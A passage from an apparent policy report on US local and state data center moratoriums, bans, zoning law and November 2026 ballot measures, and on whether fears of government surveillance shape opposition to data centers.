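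Polls offer no good evidence that the disclosure changed opinion about data centers. Annenberg measured a 12-point rise in local opposition between spring and summer, a period that includes the WIRED report, but Change Research had already recorded a much larger rise before the documents came out. The later increase seems to continue that trend, and electricity prices and local disputes were in the news throughout. Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, too early to capture any effect. YouGov's June survey found widespread fear of surveillance aimed at the government's opponents, but it cannot show a change without an earlier survey that asked the same question.

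A fairly inexpensive split-sample experiment could test whether news of the monitoring changes opposition to data centers. Half of the respondents would read a short account of the Philadelphia alert, and all would then say whether they opposed a data center in their area. If opposition is near 50 percent, a 5-point difference would be statistically significant with about 770 people in each half. Researchers should also ask whether respondents would speak at a hearing, because the monitoring might increase opposition while making people less willing to voice it. Police arrested a speaker who had run a few seconds over the time limit at a data center hearing, according to Tom's Hardware, and an arrest like that could discourage others from speaking even if they had never heard of the leaked alert.

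## Moratoriums and other limits on building data centers

Residents who speak at zoning hearings usually want their county or town to refuse a data center, delay it or attach conditions. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that more than 300 local moratoriums on data centers were in force across 45 states by early November 2026. Reviews of these moratoriums list electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy among the main reasons, but not government surveillance. Zoning law may be part of the explanation, because a council has a weak legal case if it refuses a building for what its computers do.

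### Zoning, moratoriums and bans

A zoning code lists what owners may build in each part of a town. Where data centers are a "by-right" use, a developer who meets the written standards gets a permit without a vote. Where they are a conditional or special use, officials hold a hearing on each project and can set conditions. On farmland, the developer usually needs a rezoning first, which elected officials can refuse. Many older codes don't mention data centers at all. Bommarito's survey of moratorium law, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), found that councils cite this gap more often than any other reason for a moratorium.

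Courts expect officials to spend a moratorium writing permanent rules, so a council that commissions no study and drafts nothing may lose a lawsuit. A landowner can also argue that a long moratorium takes property without compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that two moratoriums near Lake Tahoe, which lasted about 32 months in total, did not automatically require compensation, but it advised special skepticism toward any moratorium longer than a year. The median length in Bommarito's data is exactly a year. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because it had adopted a new zoning district. DeKalb County, Georgia, has extended its original 100-day moratorium several times.

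Some local governments cannot pause data center approvals. The highest courts of Virginia and Pennsylvania have ruled that localities there lack the power to impose development moratoriums, and a 2025 West Virginia law forbids them for data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, concluded that it could not adopt one and instead ended by-right development, which had allowed data centers to be built without case-by-case approval. In September 2026, nearby Prince William County moved to end by-right development too, according to Urbano's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026).

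Permanent bans are rarer than moratoriums. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the National League of Cities knew of three as of August, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September.

States and utilities can also make data centers pay more. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers, lists freezes on tax incentives in Arizona, Illinois and Ohio. Oregon created a separate electricity rate in 2025 for customers that use more than 20 megawatts. Michigan regulators approved terms requiring one utility's customers above 100 megawatts to sign 15-year contracts and pay for at least 80 percent of the power they reserve. A data center that reserved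 200 megawatts and used only 50 would still pay for 160, which protects households from paying for power plants the data center turned out not to need. Companies including Amazon, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to cover their own power and grid costs, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*

### How many moratoriums there are

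Published counts differ several-fold because trackers count different things. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites the highest count, from the energy news outlet Heatmap.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | Moratoriums on data centers, solar, wind or battery storage, including some proposals | 222, of which about 207 cover data centers |
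| Clark and colleagues | May | Counties with bans, almost all temporary | over 50 |
| National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | August | Local governments that at least tried to adopt a moratorium or ban | at least 76 |
| Heatmap, in Georgetown Climate Center | August | Local laws that ban or restrict data centers | over 530 |
| University of Virginia lab, in Hunter | Early November | Local moratoriums in force | more than 300 |

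Heatmap's figure includes laws that restrict data centers without stopping them, so it is not a count of bans. The League of Cities does not claim its list is complete. Hunter's is the best figure for pauses now in effect. The lab behind it counted 73 new moratoriums in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. One year is the most common length, so many will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. Councils will then have to extend them, replace them with permanent rules or start accepting applications.

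Where moratoriums exist depends on local governments' legal power as well as on public opposition. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had bans and only one Texas county did. Texas counties have almost no zoning authority, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

### How many projects they stop

Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells reports on political risks to data center projects, counted at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion that developers delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same period. Clark and colleagues counted only cancellations and found at least 88 since 2021.

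In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with moratoriums and reached a much smaller figure. It expected delays to only 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts of capacity planned there, or 11 percent, in three projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that the other projects avoided delays because the moratorium did not cover their site, did not affect the permit they needed or would end before it mattered.

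Both estimates can be right. Data Center Watch includes projects in places without a moratorium, and it acknowledges that regulation and an aging grid also delay construction. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt data center after protests, citing changes to the zoning ordinance. Such a project belongs in Data Center Watch's count but not in SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis also could not measure projects that developers never proposed because a town was closed to data centers. Local opposition has therefore probably stopped more construction than moratoriums have.

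The widely repeated estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed data center projects is out of date. McGuireWoods wrote that, as of August 2026, more than 100 local bans and restrictions were blocking or delaying projects worth an estimated $64 billion. Bommarito traces an identical estimate to a Data Center Watch report on early 2025, before localities had adopted most of these measures.

### Maine's bill and the mill in Jay

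Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium. Its bill, L.D. 307, would have barred towns and state agencies until November 1, 2027, from issuing permits for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more, about what 15,000 to 20,000 homes use. A 13-member council would have studied where such facilities should go and reported by February 1, 2027, leaving nine months to write rules before the freeze ended. The legislature passed the bill on April 14, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Its sponsor, Democratic representative Melanie Sachs, wanted time to write policy before the industry outgrew it.

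Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill ten days later because it did not exempt a project in Jay, a town that lost its main employer when its paper mill closed in 2023. A developer had a contract for a $550 million data center at the former mill. In the veto letter, the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026) said the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent jobs and new property tax revenue. Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill with an exemption for Jay. Lawmakers had tried to add an exemption process for projects in Jay and Sanford, according to Maine Morning Star's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026), but the final bill did not include one.

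Supporters fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. Sachs replied that saving one project put all of Maine's ratepayers at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports that Mills promised to create a study commission by executive order and signed a separate law that bars data centers from state business incentives.

The bill's stated purposes were to protect ratepayers, keep the grid reliable, limit environmental harm and guide economic development. Neither those purposes nor the governor's objections concerned who would use the computers. The wishes of a town that wanted the jobs and tax revenue prevailed over a majority of the state legislature.

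### New York, Texas and Pennsylvania

New York became the first state with a moratorium in the summer of 2026. The governor's executive order paused state environmental permits for data centers of at least 50 megawatts for up to a year, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). In August, Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reported that other governors and legislatures were hesitant to follow, although most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

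Texas, which had long courted the industry, halted new grid connections for data centers pending an audit involving ERCOT, the operator of most of the state's grid. SemiAnalysis's 2.3-gigawatt estimate excludes a separately described pause by the state's environmental regulator, so delays in Texas would add to that figure. Governor Greg Abbott also cut off state money for Flock's cameras that summer, but over surveillance rather than the grid.

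Pennsylvania's new law requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and obtain the local government's consent before they can get state permits. The state's courts do not let localities adopt moratoriums, so a township still cannot pause all applications, but it can now hold up a single project by withholding its consent.

### The votes of November 2026

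On November 3, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and took the more restrictive side in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the results as follows.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large facilities | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 | Approved |
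| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Requirements for a public vote on large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers that want tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Measures that would have allowed or supported data centers | 13 | Rejected |
| Review of certain developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

Fifteen of the 27 restrictive measures that passed were in Ohio. The three Maine towns could not have chosen a longer initial pause because state law limits local moratoriums to 180 days before renewal. Hunter's total of 47 measures apparently includes six that voters decided earlier in the year, all in favor of limits.

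These results exaggerate how hostile the country is, because restrictive measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are organized. As a check, the 13 measures favoring data centers won an average of 20.2 percent of the vote, not far below the 27 percent of Americans who told Gallup in March that they favored a local data center. However, these were small places, and the average gives each the same weight regardless of population.

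A resident who fears police databases can vote for a ban without giving a legal reason, so fear of surveillance could in principle have contributed more to these results than to any zoning decision. It isn't possible to tell from the returns whether it did.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national halt to data center construction. According to Brookings, their bill would cover data centers with peak loads above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. Construction could resume once Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people".

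That condition does not mention privacy, civil rights or government surveillance. A comprehensive law might well restrict police use of AI, but Congress could also claim to have met the condition with rules that cover only dangerous weapons and job losses. The two sponsors addressed surveillance more directly in another bill, which would ban license plate cameras.

Even so, the moratorium bill ties construction to rules on AI, which the local and state measures do not. A county can demand quieter fans before it lifts a pause, but it cannot write national rules for AI. If Congress did include limits on surveillance, the pause on construction would become leverage for restricting how AI is used. However, the pause has no end date and depends on Congress, which has yet to pass a law on agencies' purchases of personal data. The bill has gained little support, though Representative Frank Pallone,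 the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium.

### Do the rules that passed mention surveillance?

*The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) reviews more than 700 proposed and enacted federal, state and local policies and sorts the issues they address into four groups: electricity rates and the grid, water, environmental and neighborhood effects, and secrecy. Bommarito, who analyzed 348 moratorium texts, describes concerns about water, electricity rates, noise, property values and the small number of permanent jobs. Hunter reports that most of the reasons in moratoriums prompted by residents involved utility rates, water or higher costs. Some of these documents may mention surveillance, but too few do for any of the three reviews to list it.

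Limits on secrecy come closest to addressing surveillance. New Jersey, Wisconsin and Oklahoma have considered bills against confidentiality agreements between developers and officials. In St. Charles, Missouri, such an agreement was a main point of dispute before a data center project collapsed, and the city later banned data centers permanently. This fits the idea that secrecy itself creates opposition. However, the disclosure bills cover only project details, financial incentives and environmental effects. Residents would learn how much water a building uses, but not whether one of the tenant's customers is a police contractor.

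In Memphis, Brookings describes a fight over air quality around Elon Musk's data center. Residents who already face high cancer risks feared pollution from the turbines that power it, a community group began monitoring the air, and the NAACP sued. Residents also came to the city council to support a moratorium. They already know whose data center they live beside, so if suspicion about how a company uses its computers were a major cause of opposition, it should be visible there.

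### What zoning law lets a council consider

Local governments regulate land under the police power, the states' authority to protect public health, safety, morals and general welfare. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld zoning on that basis and said courts should defer to a local decision if its connection to those purposes is "fairly debatable". Bommarito thinks limits on data centers easily meet this test because the centers' electricity demand, water use, backup generator exhaust and noise affect people nearby.

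Surveillance has no such connection to the site. If an agency searches a person's location records, the harm is the same whether the server is next door or in another state. A council that gave surveillance as its reason would also struggle to prove that the data center would be used for it, since the tenants' customers are confidential and can change after the vote. The developer could complain of unequal treatment, because a data center makes the same noise whether it serves a bank or the police. If the council objected to a federal customer, it could violate the rule against discriminating against those who do business with the federal government, which also made Utah's water bill vulnerable.

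A council could argue that "general welfare" includes residents' privacy, but it would seldom need to risk that argument. Moratoriums and rezonings are legislative decisions, and courts usually ask only whether a reasonable council could have had a legitimate purpose. A council that cites water and traffic will probably win even if half the speakers at the hearing talked about spying. A special use permit is harder to refuse because the zoning already allows that kind of project, and opponents have to show that it fails a specific criterion, such as one on noise or setbacks.

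### The lawsuit in Saline Township

Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, got a data center that its board had rejected. The most detailed account is in *Community Data Center Opposition Playbook* by Carrithers (2026), an activist who openly sides with the township. The board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning 575 acres for a project serving OpenAI and Oracle. Two days later the developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued.

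The plaintiffs alleged exclusionary zoning, meaning that a municipality had used its code to shut out a legitimate land use altogether. Courts developed the doctrine to stop wealthy towns from keeping out affordable housing. Saline Township's code included an industrial district but had assigned no land to it, so a developer could not build a data center anywhere in the township.

The developer threatened to seek damages from the township, whose annual budget was about $747,000. The township's attorney advised that it would probably lose, so the board settled. The settlement lets the project go ahead but bars expansion, limits noise and forbids cooling by evaporation, which uses a lot of water. The developer also agreed to pay $8 million to local fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million into a community fund. Construction has begun on the project, which Carrithers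 values at $16 billion.

The township's zoning code had no place for a data center, so the lawsuit would have threatened it whatever reasons the board had given, even with good evidence about water. Saline Township is therefore a poor example of a refusal that failed because the board raised the wrong objection. The settlement does show what opponents can win through zoning. Every term concerns land, water, noise or money, and none limits what OpenAI or Oracle may do with the computers. The case also shows how a lawsuit can burden a small government. The neighboring city of Saline responded by unanimously adopting a one-year moratorium so that it could write data center rules before anyone applied.

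### Do opponents argue about water because they cannot argue about surveillance?

Carrithers's guide offers some evidence that they do. Carrithers worries about surveillance but coaches opponents to begin with water. The guide says the three arguments that work best at hearings are water, jobs and tax breaks, and its sample letter to officials adds only a question about confidentiality agreements. Another part of the guide warns that the FBI can use national security letters to demand records from data centers without a court order, and proposes that residents ask the developer about such demands in public. The FBI can use these letters to get only certain records, such as subscriber and billing information, not the contents of messages.

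The guide, however, recommends starting with water for persuasive rather than legal reasons, because water figures are the easiest to calculate and the hardest to dismiss. It doesn't tell anyone to hide a fear, but it warns that a resident who tells officials that police are tracking opponents as terrorists will lose their attention. The guide is also one organizer's advice, so it can't show how many people at a hearing are holding something back.

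Opinion polls are evidence against the idea that the law alone keeps surveillance out of the debate over data centers. People who answer a national survey do not have to convince a zoning board, but at most 13 percent of the opponents in Gallup's survey gave reasons that could include privacy. If the idea were right, surveillance should have come up far more often there. Legal rules probably remove some talk of surveillance from hearings and nearly all of it from official findings, but they cannot be the main reason it is rare.

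A researcher could settle the matter by anonymously surveying people as they leave a hearing, asking what they said, what worried them most and whether anyone had advised them on what to say. Comparing hearings with ballot measure campaigns would also help, since campaigners may use any argument that wins votes.

### For and against moratoriums

Supporters of moratoriums want local governments to have more time to evaluate proposals. A township whose code predates data centers may have to judge a billion-dollar project with a part-time planning staff, and the effects of a mistake will last for decades. Some places now act before anyone proposes a project. Hunter names Oshkosh, Wisconsin, and Grand County, Utah, among others, and Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, calls such early action a new phase in the politics of data centers. A pause also gives a town bargaining power,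 because a developer in a hurry may accept conditions in exchange for ending it. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* goes further and recommends that local governments ban new data centers where they can and, where they cannot, write approval standards strict enough to let them reject bad applications.

Brookings argues that a pause alone solves little. It does not slow projects already underway, and it is useful only if officials use the time to collect data, require disclosure and negotiate with companies. The oversight Brookings proposes covers electricity rates, pollution and community benefits, but not surveillance. It also thinks broad permanent bans would damage the digital economy. Many moratoriums look hastily written. In Bommarito's sample, 59 percent do not define what they restrict and 77 percent contain no exemptions, the omission that led to the veto in Maine. However,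 64 percent state an intention to study the subject, as Brookings recommends.

Members of both parties have rejected a federal moratorium on national-security grounds, arguing that advanced AI needs enormous computing capacity and that a country that delays building it may fall behind China. The Trump administration has also tried to speed up construction. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies to expedite reviews of data center projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and a law he signed on December 3, 2026, streamlines federal permits for infrastructure. Local governments still decide whether to allow data centers, because the projects usually need no federal permit. Carrithers disputes the national-security argument, saying that the electricity grid is what limits AI in the United States, so forcing projects on unwilling towns would not speed up the country's progress.

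Local moratoriums have so far been a small obstacle to national goals. SemiAnalysis expects them to delay 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. A federal halt would stop most large new projects at once and for an unknown period, so the security argument is much stronger against the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill than against a township's one-year pause. The argument supports building data centers somewhere in the country, and some places, such as Jay, have asked for one.
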